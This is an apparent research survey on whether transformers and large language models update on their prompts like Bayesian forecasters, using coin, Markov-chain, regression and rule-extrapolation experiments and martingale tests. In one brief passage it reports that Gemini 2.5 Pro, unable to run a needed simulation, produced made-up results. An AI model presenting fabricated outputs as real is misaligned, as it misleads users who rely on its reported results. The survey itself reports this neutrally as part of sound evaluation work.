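In *A Research Question*, his note with the two biased coins and the fair one, Huszár asks what happens when a network that forecasts like a Bayesian on prompts from its training family receives a prompt from outside that family. The network might continue as a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong, do better than that, or produce garbage. Huszár considers all three possible because training hardly constrains what the network does on such prompts.

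The training coins in the note land heads 1/3 or 2/3 of the time. About one training sequence in 4,500 has exactly 50 heads in its first 100 flips, and about one in 10²⁷ has exactly 500 in its first 1,000. A prompt like the second is so rare that a network could give absurd forecasts after it with no measurable effect on its training loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models in general have this property, since two models can have the same test loss and behave very differently. On such prompts, a network's behavior depends on its architecture and the details of its training.

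### Sources with shared structure

Feder and Urbanke have run the most exact tests of this question. Apart from the coins, their sources are Markov chains. A transition matrix describes each chain, with one row per token that gives the probabilities of the next token. They drew new matrices for every training sequence, so a network could learn only what the matrices had in common. The main families were these:

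- Known pairs: each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol follows its own chain on eight values. A forecaster who knows this has to learn two 8 × 8 matrices, with 112 free probabilities, and not one 64 × 64 matrix with 4,032.
- Hidden pairs: each of 16 tokens stands for a pair, but the table that matches tokens to pairs changes with every sequence.
- Shared base: the 64 rows of the matrix are all variations on one unknown list of token frequencies, so what follows one token gives information about what follows the others.
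- Uniform base: the 64 rows have nothing in common except how uneven they are.

A number called the depth, unrelated to the network's layers, sets how uneven the rows are. At depth 0 each row equals the base frequencies, and greater depths concentrate the probability on fewer tokens.

The reference is a Bayesian predictor that is given the family and the prior but not the matrices that generated the current sequence. When the pairs are hidden, it must average over 259,459,200 possible tables. After 1,024 tokens, its regret against the true source is 0.038 bits per token. Eight-layer networks with 26 million parameters reached 0.040. Two-layer networks trained on a quarter as much data reached only about 0.14, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs.

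In the shared-base family, the eight-layer networks stayed within 0.007 bits of the Bayesian at every prompt length tested. With hidden pairs, they came within 0.01 bits only on long prompts. After 256 tokens the gap was still above 0.02 bits, probably because many tables are still plausible then and the average over them is hard to imitate.

These experiments also give some evidence about realizability at the level of weights. Quadrupling the training data reduced a two-layer network's gap on hidden pairs only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, while doubling the data reduced an eight-layer network's gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Feder and Urbanke attribute the two-layer network's small improvement to its limited capacity. If they are right, two layers are too few to express the Bayesian predictor, but eight are enough to express it approximately.

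### Shuffled labels

To test a network outside its training family, Feder and Urbanke used the known pairs and shuffled the 64 labels of each test source. The shuffle is fixed throughout a sequence, so the source is exactly as predictable as before. But the network and the Bayesian both still map each label to the pair it stood for in training, and the resulting symbols no longer follow two independent chains.

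An example with four labels, the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, shows the problem. Suppose the left bit is always 0 and the right bit is a fair coin flip. The sequence then contains only 00 and 01, and a forecaster who knows the source loses 1 bit per token. Swapping the labels 01 and 11 gives a sequence of 00 and 11 in random order, on which a forecaster who knows the source and the swap still loses 1 bit per token. A pair of independent chains cannot represent that the two bits now always agree. Each bit on its own looks like a fair coin flip, so the best such pair gives all four labels a probability of 1/4 and loses 2 bits per token. The misfit is therefore 1 bit per token, however long the sequence.

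In general, write U and V for the symbols read from the current label, and U′ and V′ for those read from the next one. Let H(A | B) be the average loss in forecasting A for someone who knows B and the correct probabilities. The misfit is

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

The sum of the first two terms is the loss of the best pair of independent chains, and the last term is the loss of the true source. Feder and Urbanke calculated the misfit from the matrices of the test sources, without fitting anything to a network's forecasts. They compared it with the regret, in bits per token, at the end of the prompt.

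| Depth | Predicted limit | Bayesian, 1,024 tokens | Two-layer network | Four-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.966 | 1.039 | 1.040 | 1.034 and 1.039 |
| 4 | 2.237 | 2.299 | 2.309 | 2.300 and 2.305 |

The measured values are slightly above the limits because 1,024 tokens aren't quite enough to find the best pair of chains. At depth 4, the two-layer network's regret on unshuffled labels was only 0.066 bits. Shuffling the labels removed most of its advantage over uniform guessing, since the loss is 3.11 bits per token for the true source, 5.34 for the best pair of chains, and 6 for uniform guessing.

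At the end of the prompt, the two-layer network made nearly the same wrong forecast as the Bayesian. The KL divergence from the Bayesian's forecast to the network's was below 0.005 bits.

The shuffled source is misspecified at the level of context, but not because of a limit in the architecture. The uniform-base family contains every transition matrix without zeros, including the shuffled ones, and Feder and Urbanke trained a network of the same size on that family. Including more families in training also adds little loss. In another experiment, they mixed three families without revealing which one each sequence came from. This uncertainty adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to a Bayesian's loss over the whole sequence. At depth 4, leaving out the right family adds more than that on every token.

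On shorter prompts, the two-layer network did worse than the Bayesian. After 32 tokens, the gap was 0.21 bits at depth 4 and 0.32 bits at depth 1. With four layers, the gaps shrank to about 0.06 and 0.09 bits. In this experiment, increasing the network's size therefore made it more like a misspecified Bayesian and didn't help it overcome the misspecification.

### Sources that change midway

Another test starts with an ordinary sequence of known pairs. After 256 tokens, one or both symbols switch to a new transition matrix. No training sequence contains such a switch, so the Bayesian predictor keeps using the old tokens as evidence about the new matrix and adapts slowly. Because it handles the two symbols separately, switching both should increase its loss by exactly twice as much as switching one.

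At depth 4 with two new matrices, the two-layer network's extra regret at the end of the prompt was 0.350 bits, against a prediction of 0.345. This prediction is twice the network's own extra regret with one new matrix, so the agreement shows only that the network keeps the symbols separate. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the symbols separately and alike would pass. Comparing the network directly with the Bayesian is a stricter test, which the network also passed, with a total regret of 0.416 bits against the Bayesian's 0.417.

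Feder and Urbanke ran two further tests inside the training family. One examined predictions made right after a token first appears, when the prompt contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base family, the other tokens still provide information about what comes next. After 64 tokens at depth 1, a network saved 0.793 bits compared with uniform guessing, and the Bayesian predictor saved 0.799. In the uniform-base family, the other tokens provide none, and the network's forecasts were almost uniform.

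The remaining test measures the benefit of copying, or raising the probability of whatever followed the same token earlier. Feder and Urbanke trained a control network on sequences in random order, from which it could learn how common each token is but not what follows it. After 64 tokens at depth 3, the ordinary network's advantage over the control was 0.263 bits, and the Bayesian predictor's advantage over a version that uses only token frequencies was 0.262 bits. At depth 0, token order carries no information, and using it made the predictions of both the network and the Bayesian predictor slightly worse.

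All these sources are artificial, with at most 64 tokens, and some of the results come from a single training run. Feder and Urbanke add that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. They expect a language model to keep incurring extra loss from a mismatch on unfamiliar text, however long the prompt is, but only if its training data resemble fresh draws from a stable family.

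### A coin between two hypotheses

The same paper includes an experiment close to Huszár's. Feder and Urbanke took the network trained on coins with a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads and gave it flips of a 40 per cent coin. An exact Bayesian settles on the 20 per cent coin, which has a misfit of 0.151 bits per flip. After 256 flips, the network's regret was 0.130 bits, slightly better than the Bayesian's.

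The network had not inferred the true probability, however. A constant forecast of about 21.2 per cent would give the same regret. That forecast corresponds to a posterior probability of 2 per cent for the 80 per cent coin, whereas Bayes' rule gives about 10⁻³¹ after a typical prompt of this kind. For comparison, the network trained on coins of every bias had a regret of 0.003 bits, the same as its Bayesian reference.

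Departing from Bayes' rule doesn't always help. In another test, the coin's chance of heads changed from 20 to 80 per cent after 128 flips. A Bayesian needs about 128 flips of the new coin to outweigh the old ones, and while it is still certain that the old coin is in use, it loses an extra 1.2 bits per flip. At one point during this period the network's regret was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian's, but by the 256th flip it was 0.03 bits higher.

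Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in small-scale experiments, reported in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*. Their transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to collapse onto a single component of the training mixture. Ujváry and colleagues compare this to tempering and note that it may help under misspecification.

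Whether leaving some weight on the 80 per cent coin improves the forecast depends on the real coin. If the real coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, weights of 2/3 on the 20 per cent coin and 1/3 on the 80 per cent coin would forecast it exactly, so leaving some weight on the latter moves the forecast in the right direction. If the real coin lands heads 10 per cent of the time, any weight on the 80 per cent coin makes the forecast worse. A network that merely stops short of certainty would therefore do better than the Bayesian in the first case and worse in the second, without having detected that its hypotheses were wrong.

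### Prompts that no hypothesis allows

Ujváry and colleagues also found that transformers can combine rules sensibly on prompts for which the Bayesian posterior is undefined. Earlier, in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues trained networks on artificial languages in which every sequence obeys two rules. In one language, the a's come before the b's and there are equally many of each. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the order rule, and no continuation can repair this, but adding one "a" would make the numbers equal. A network that completes the prompt this way has extrapolated one rule to a case where the other is broken.

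The posterior is undefined here because no sequence in the training family begins with "bbaab". The 40 per cent coin is a milder case. Its posterior is still defined, because each training coin gives every sequence of flips a nonzero probability, even if it is very small.

Mészáros and colleagues compared five architectures on six languages. Transformers did best on the four more complex languages, which include the language of a's and b's and several systems of nested or paired brackets. They struggled on the two simplest, which require telling whether the number of a's is even. In one, every sequence must also start with "b". When prompts broke this rule by starting with "a", LSTMs still produced an even number of a's in 86 per cent of cases. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the sequence, did so in 59 per cent and transformers in 45 per cent, compared with 50 per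 cent expected by chance.

The three architectures had almost identical test losses in that experiment, which supports the point that loss doesn't determine behaviour. But the transformers also did poorly on familiar prompts. Their accuracy was only 39 per cent on prompts that obeyed both rules, and their results varied widely between training runs. The accuracies for all three architectures are somewhat inflated because Mészáros and colleagues report the highest value rather than the value at the lowest test loss.

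Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalized Bayesian inference "using only the training data" can explain such behaviour. *Transcending Bayesian Inference* (2025), which reports closely related experiments, suggests that transformers learn general algorithms in addition to fitting the training mixture.

However, a Bayesian with a wider hypothesis class could behave in the same way. Suppose its hypotheses include each rule alone and both together, and each hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over the strings it allows. Of the 252 strings of ten letters with equal numbers of a's and b's, only one has all the a's first. Every training string of this length therefore favours the hypothesis with both rules over the equal-numbers rule alone by 252 to 1, so after training the equal-numbers rule alone has almost no probability left. But "bbaab" is impossible under any hypothesis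 that includes the order rule, so the posterior moves entirely to the equal-numbers rule alone, and the Bayesian completes the prompt as the successful networks do.

Mészáros and colleagues propose an ideal of this kind, inspired by Solomonoff induction, which extends the simplest theories consistent with the training data. This ideal is uncomputable, but they found a hint of a similar preference for simplicity in a transformer. While training on the language of a's and b's, the transformer first learned a set of sequences that obey the easier rule and later narrowed this to the language itself. The wider class doesn't contradict Ujváry and colleagues, because its extra hypotheses come from a prior that the training mixture doesn't contain.

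### Instructions that never came with the task

Ordinary language can also produce prompts that a strict Bayesian can't handle. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of an Indian English speaker who writes "please revert with the numbers" and means "reply". If the training data use this instruction only for undoing changes, it has zero probability under the task of replying. A Bayesian then rules that task out, no matter how many worked examples the prompt includes.

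Tong and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a finite one. A transformer represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and embeddings form a continuous space. They can therefore smoothly extend the score that compares the two tasks along a path from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, and the score is still finite at the end. They prove that a predictor extended in this way approaches the correct answer exponentially fast as the number of examples grows.

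Suppose the unfamiliar instruction counts as 20 bits of evidence against the intended task, and each example provides 2 bits in its favour. The evidence balances after 10 examples, and after 20 the odds favour the intended task by about a million to one. Repeating the same instruction beside every example doesn't add to the penalty in their model. But if each example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction that counts as 3 bits against the intended task, each additional example shifts the evidence a net 1 bit against it.

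Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the training data don't determine the size of the penalty. It depends on how the network extends its scores to instructions it never saw with the task. The theorem for the actual network also includes an error term for its distance from the idealized predictor, and that term must stay small. So the result explains how a network could recover from a prompt with zero probability, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular network will.

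An unfamiliar task is harder than an unfamiliar instruction, because examples can't identify a task that isn't among the model's hypotheses. Tong and colleagues suggest that a model can still carry out such a task if someone supplies a plan that divides it into familiar subtasks. Each subtask is then realizable, even though the whole task is not. But errors accumulate across subtasks, and one unreliable subtask can make the final result wrong.

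### Priors outside the range of training

A learner's prior can also be wrong about which tasks are common, even if it rules none out. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) studied this in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, using a small transformer trained on regression tasks with eight coefficients. Each prompt contained 20 complete datasets from related tasks, followed by the target dataset. Within a prompt, the coefficients of every task came from normal distributions with the same mean μ, which varied between −8 and 8 across prompts. The network could therefore use the earlier datasets to learn about the prior for the target.

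Zhu and colleagues compared the network with a Bayesian predictor given the same datasets and the correct form of the prior, including the range for μ. For linear regression with μ in that range, the forecasts of both closely matched those of a Bayesian predictor given μ itself. When μ was outside the range, the network did better than the Bayesian predictor that inferred μ, as long as the target dataset was small.

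Suppose that μ is 12. The earlier datasets point clearly to 12, but such a Bayesian's prior rules out anything above 8, so its estimate stops at 8. A typical coefficient then lies four standard deviations from where the Bayesian expects it. This error matters less when the target dataset is large, because the normal distribution gives every coefficient some probability. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network does better than the Bayesian because it can extrapolate to new priors.

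The pattern was different when they changed the shape of the prior by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values as its parameter ν gets smaller. A network trained only with ν at about 20 still forecast well when ν was about 2.7, but its forecasts deteriorated at ν = 1 and below, where the distribution no longer has a mean. A Bayesian with the same limited prior forecast well and badly at almost the same values of ν. Networks that had also trained on very small values of ν came close to the exact forecasts throughout.

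Extrapolation failed badly on real weather data. The task was to predict air temperatures, and the extra datasets came from the same region at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, two extra datasets reduced the mean squared error on new data from 0.004 to 0.003. When the network trained on the first half of the year and predicted the second half, the extra datasets raised the error from 0.007 to 1.254, although they had improved predictions for the last two weeks of June. All three outcomes that Huszár considered possible therefore occur in practice.

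### Explaining the differences

The size of the misfit doesn't explain whether a network behaves like the Bayesian. With shuffled labels, the misfit was over 2 bits per token at depth 4, and the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian. With the 40 per cent coin, the misfit was only 0.15 bits per flip, but the network departed noticeably from the Bayesian.

Both sources left room for improvement, at least in the simple case with four labels, so room for improvement does not fully explain the difference. In that case, an equal mixture of "both bits are always 0" and "both bits are always 1" would forecast 00 and 11 perfectly. A less certain learner could therefore have gained from the shuffled labels, but Feder and Urbanke's networks settled on much the same forecasts as the Bayesian.

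A better explanation may come from Feder and Urbanke, who hypothesize that a transformer imitates a Bayesian by using attention to collect the relevant counts from the prompt and its other layers to convert them into a forecast. The network learns this conversion only for counts that occur in training. After the shuffle, each symbol still produces an 8 × 8 table of counts, and the training family includes every chain that could produce such a table. The network can therefore convert the counts as usual, even though the shuffle has changed the dependence between the symbols, because it never needed to measure that dependence.

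The 40 per cent coin gives about 102 heads in 256 flips, while a 20 per cent coin gives 51 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The network had practically no training on counts eight standard deviations from the average, so its forecast for the 40 per cent coin depends on how it extrapolates. The same could be true of the regression tasks with μ outside the training range. This explanation fits the results with extreme coefficients less well, because the network's failures there resembled the Bayesian predictor's even though many of the values must have been unfamiliar. Feder and Urbanke also note that Panwar and colleagues, whose networks matched the Bayesian predictor on mixtures of tasks, found departures from it outside the training families.

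Network size may also matter. The coin network had only about 117,000 parameters, and Feder and Urbanke trained just one for each prior. On shuffled labels, larger networks were closer to the Bayesian predictor, so a larger coin network might also come closer to the Bayesian predictor's regret of 0.151 bits. That would mean the small network's advantage was an accident of imperfect training. An advantage that persisted in large, well-trained networks would be better evidence that transformers extrapolate differently from Bayes' rule.

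The rule-extrapolation experiments raise a different problem, because a Bayesian whose hypothesis class is the training family gives no forecast to compare with the results. A forecast requires a wider class, and a class chosen after seeing the results can fit almost any behaviour. Feder and Urbanke's mismatch test is more convincing because the training family and the test sources determined the predicted loss in advance. For a comparable test of rule extrapolation, researchers would specify the extra hypotheses and their prior beforehand, calculate how often each rule should still hold when the other is broken, and compare these frequencies with the completions of trained networks.

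## Whether large language models update on their context as a Bayesian would

Researchers who train a network on artificial sequences wrote the program that generates the data, so they can calculate the posterior predictive, the forecast an exact Bayesian would make. Nobody can calculate it for a large language model, because the model trains on web pages, books and code, and there is no list of the sources behind them or of how often each occurs.

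Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can test for properties that the forecasts of every Bayesian of a certain kind must have, whatever its prior. Or they can give the model a simple task, such as forecasting coin flips, and compare it with a Bayesian whose prior seems reasonable for that task. With the second method, a discrepancy may mean only that the model has a different prior.

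### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A forecaster treats observations as exchangeable if it gives every ordering of the same observations the same probability. Laplace's rule does this. For example, it gives head, head, tail a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tail, head, head 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster treats an endless sequence as exchangeable if and only if it forecasts like a Bayesian whose hypotheses all describe independent draws from a fixed distribution.

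Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test. After data x, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

P(observation n + 1 is z | x) = P(observation n + k is z | x)

For example, after two heads in three flips, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 3/5 chance of heads. To forecast the flip after that, we average over the two possible outcomes of the next flip and get 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6, which is again 3/5.

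*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a clinical trial to explain why it matters whether a language model updates as a Bayesian would. A drug company gives 50 patients a new headache drug and 50 others ibuprofen, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, the company considers stopping early. A language model reads the first 50 results and generates the remaining 50 one at a time. The company repeats this many times and continues the trial if the drug does well enough on average.

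The order of the patients carries no information, so it shouldn't matter whether the model generates a given patient first or last. If the martingale property fails, the order does matter, because the model's average forecast changes as it conditions on its own output, even though no new patient has taken the drug.

### Tests on generated continuations

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models a set of observations and had them generate more. They then checked whether early and late generated values had the same average, and whether the relation between two values depended on how far apart they were. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian reference model, whose prior made almost no difference with this much data.

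In the main coin experiment, the models read 50 flips of a coin with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of heads. When they generated 25 more flips, most results were within the expected range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. In another experiment, which didn't include GPT-4, the models read 100 numbers from a normal distribution, and all except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read descriptions of 80 patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease, and both models failed.

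Falck and colleagues put more weight on the short continuations because, they acknowledge, long ones are a severe test. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going astray at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of doing so at least once over 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance over 100.

They also measured how uncertainty shrinks with more data, taking the spread in the share of heads across many continuations as the measure of uncertainty. Aswadi and colleagues later used a similar method to recover posteriors. For a Bayesian, four times as many flips should halve the spread. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

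These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3.

### Order-dependent hypotheses

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, which is right for data that the model should treat as exchangeable. But they go too far in saying that a model that fails the test isn't following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning.

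Suppose a forecaster is certain that each coin flip has a 70 per cent chance of matching the previous one. After a head, it gives the next flip a 0.7 chance of heads and the flip after that a 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 chance. Because these probabilities differ, it fails the martingale test. It is still a consistent Bayesian with one hypothesis, and if the flips really behave this way, the source is realizable.

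A language model that generates text one token at a time is consistent in the same sense. Multiplying its successive forecasts gives a probability for every whole sequence, and each forecast is the correct conditional probability under that distribution. If its continuations fail a test, the distribution therefore gives weight to hypotheses in which order matters. Giving them weight is sensible for most text, where the order of sentences matters, but a mistake for patients in a trial.

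Passing the test doesn't establish realizability either. Laplace's rule treats all flips as exchangeable, so it passes after any sequence. It passes even on alternating flips, where its log loss is a full bit per flip higher than that of a predictor that knows the pattern.

### The cost of order effects

A model whose forecasts depend on an irrelevant order may still forecast almost as well as a Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure the cost in log loss. Let B be the Bayesian forecast, Q the model's forecast for one ordering of the prompt, and Q̄ the average of Q over all orderings that preserve the task. Then

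average of D(B ‖ Q) = D(B ‖ Q̄) + cost of using a single ordering

and the last term is never negative. For example, suppose that the right forecast is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 for one ordering and 0.4 for the other. The average forecast is exactly right, but using either ordering alone costs 0.029 bits.

Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on sequences of zeros and ones. They mixed 1 per cent uniform guessing into the models' predictions to rule out forecasts of zero. After 256 observations, the excess loss on a single ordering was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. Predictions averaged over orderings diverged from the Bayesian's by only about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, respectively. On this task, most of the departure from Bayes therefore comes from sensitivity to the order of the observations.

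These excess losses are small per forecast but not negligible. A Bayesian that starts ignorant of the coin's bias has an expected excess loss of about 0.003 bits on the 256th flip, and the smaller model's is about seven times that. If it stayed at 0.020 bits, it would add up to one bit every 50 flips.

The order effects seem to come from how transformers track position. They disappeared when Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without any position information. In the smaller Qwen model, restarting the position count at each example reduced the variation between orderings by a factor of 21, though the model's loss rose slightly.

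The added loss from using a single ordering varies more with ordinary text. When the prompts contained between 3 and 60 passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging over orderings reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. The right order-independent forecast isn't known in this case, so these figures measure only the added loss from using one ordering, not the whole distance from a Bayesian forecast.

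### How much of the past a forecast uses

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favourable conclusion than Falck and colleagues. Before seeing any flips, all the models they tested favoured heads. Those without instruction tuning typically gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including example flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, although some error remained after 100.

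They then gave the models 50 flips of a coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads, followed by 50 flips of one with a 25 per cent chance. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin, which adds each flip to a running count of heads or tails, adapted to the change more slowly than the models did. Multiplying both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip fit the models better. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary update. With a smaller γ, old flips gradually lose influence and the total count levels off at about 1/(1 − γ) flips, shown in the last column.

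| Model | Fitted γ | Effective number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount and attribute most of the error to poor priors, but the discount looks more than slight. On a fair coin, a forecaster with an effective memory of eight flips has an excess loss of roughly 0.05 bits per flip however long the sequence is, whereas the excess loss of a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin approaches zero. The discount still helped on this sequence because the coin changed.

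The discounted update also shows that a model could pass the martingale test without treating the flips as exchangeable. If the current forecast of heads is p, and the next flip comes up heads with probability p, then the expected forecast after that flip is still p. This holds for any γ, so the rule has the martingale property. But when γ is below one, the rule gives recent flips more weight, so its forecasts depend on the order of the flips.

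In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to one half. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often overshot, with forecasts near 0 or 1 for coins whose chance of heads was 25 or 75 per cent. In a second task, the models read a user's film ratings. Larger models were better at inferring which of four types the user belonged to, but this didn't reliably improve their forecasts of how the user would rate a particular film not among those shown. A Bayesian would derive those forecasts from the posterior over types.

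### Preferring the simpler rule

Bayesian updating also favours simple explanations when several fit the data. A flexible family of hypotheses has to spread its probability over many possible datasets, so it gives less to any particular one. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, test for this preference with Markov chains. Some of their training chains chose each token on the basis of the previous one, and others on the basis of the previous three. Any chain with the shorter memory is also a special case of the longer kind. For a long sequence of T tokens,

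log P(sequence | family) ≈ log-likelihood of the best fit − ½ × (free probabilities) × log T

With two symbols, a model that conditions on only the previous token has 2 free probabilities, and one that conditions on the previous three has 8. If both fit equally well, the odds in favour of the simpler model grow roughly as the cube of the sequence length. The trained transformer accordingly used only the previous token when that was sufficient and the previous three when it wasn't.

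When Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on chains with the longer memory, the preference disappeared. The transformer kept using three tokens even when one was enough, as a Bayesian with only those hypotheses would. The preference therefore depended on the chains used in training, much like the preference for low frequencies in Panwar and colleagues' experiments depended on the training data.

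They also tested GPT-4. Each prompt listed strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three particular bits. On a new string for which the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the copying rule. It switched to the majority rule when the examples fitted only that rule.

One would expect this from a Bayesian, but the test is fairly weak. Suppose a Bayesian considers copying and majority equally likely, and every rule within each family equally likely. For five bits there are 5 copying rules and 10 majority rules, so the Bayesian favours any one copying rule over any one majority rule by only 2 to 1. Examples that fit both rules can't change these odds. Any learner that tries simple rules first would also pass. The test also used only GPT-4's most likely answer, not its probabilities.

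### Newer models and written reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer can do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave five models an invented scientific problem with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated the prior and the probability of every result. None of the models updated accurately without reasoning. By the end, these models gave the true class, on average, over 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent throughout.

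A harder version had no exact formula for the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run one, the model produced made-up results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a suitable simulation, and its answers closely matched the Bayesian's.

The prompt contained all the hypotheses, including the true one, so the problem was realizable by design. The experiment tests whether a model can carry out Bayes' rule as a calculation. Good results don't imply that the model's ordinary next-token forecasts come from a posterior.

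Filbry and colleagues also looked for contradictions between a model's stated probabilities. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes will occur, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who buys a one-dollar bet on each at those prices pays $1.10 and is certain to get back only $1. When they asked about related events in separate chats, they found contradictions of this kind in over half the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Such contradictions show real incoherence, unlike a failed martingale test on one continuous text, because no single probability distribution could produce all the answers.

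Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a related problem in more recent models. They described the same coin flips either as a full record or as a count of heads and tails, which are equivalent for a Bayesian who treats the flips as exchangeable. They then added 16 new flips and used the shift in the model's estimate to calculate how many new flips the old evidence was worth.

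If 48 of 64 flips were heads, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.74 that the next flip is heads. After 16 more flips with only 4 heads, it gives 0.65. A learner that counts the original 64 flips as only 20, with the same share of heads, starts at almost the same forecast, 0.73, but falls to 0.53 after the 16 new flips. The change in forecast therefore distinguishes the two learners much better than the first forecast does.

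Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 flips the weight of 20 to 53 flips when shown them as a record, and of 9 to 151 flips when shown them as a count. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts, added the new flips, and gave the evidence a weight of 58 to 67 flips in either form. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the record.

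Li and colleagues propose that the models don't store the amount of evidence behind an estimate but re-estimate it from the text each time. This would explain why writing the counts down helps. It would also mean that many models, at least when they answer directly, have no single posterior about the coin that determines all their answers.

### Tests against the true process

A Bayesian's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction on average, but this holds only if the average is taken using the Bayesian's own forecasts. Huszár's learner, for example, considers two possible coins, one with a 1/3 chance of heads and one with a 2/3 chance. If it currently gives the 2/3 coin a probability of 0.8, a head raises this to 0.889 and a tail lowers it to 0.667. The learner forecasts heads with probability 0.6, so by its own forecast the average belief after the flip is still 0.8. If the coin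 is actually fair, the average is instead 0.778.

Real data can therefore reveal this kind of misspecification, but data the model generates can't. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test that can use outside evidence. The test measures whether a model's earlier belief predicts how its belief changes, and treats a positive relation as a sign of entrenchment. Huszár's learner would show a negative relation on a fair coin, because its beliefs tend to move back towards one half. Yet it updates by Bayes' rule at every step, so predictable changes in response to real evidence can come from wrong hypotheses as well as wrong updating.

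It is hard to tell these apart from beliefs alone. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, asks which sequences of beliefs a Bayesian with a wrong model of the evidence could have. If the model is right, the average posterior must equal the prior. If it may be wrong, it is enough that the prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that for some λ above zero,

prior = λ × (average posterior) + (1 − λ) × (some other distribution)

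Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 for hypothesis A and ends at 0.9 whatever happens. They could be a Bayesian, even though this looks like plain bias. The condition holds with λ = 5/9 and another distribution that gives A no probability, since 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5. The person could believe that the evidence they keep receiving is certain under A and has a probability of only 1/9 otherwise, in which case Bayes' rule gives exactly 0.9. Their model also includes a 4/9 chance of evidence that would rule out A, but that evidence never comes.

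Molavi shows that if there are finitely many hypotheses and the prior gives each some probability, the condition excludes essentially nothing. (With unlimited ranges of values, it does exclude some cases, such as posteriors with heavier tails than the prior.) Molavi therefore doubts that testing for Bayesian updating is feasible in many settings.

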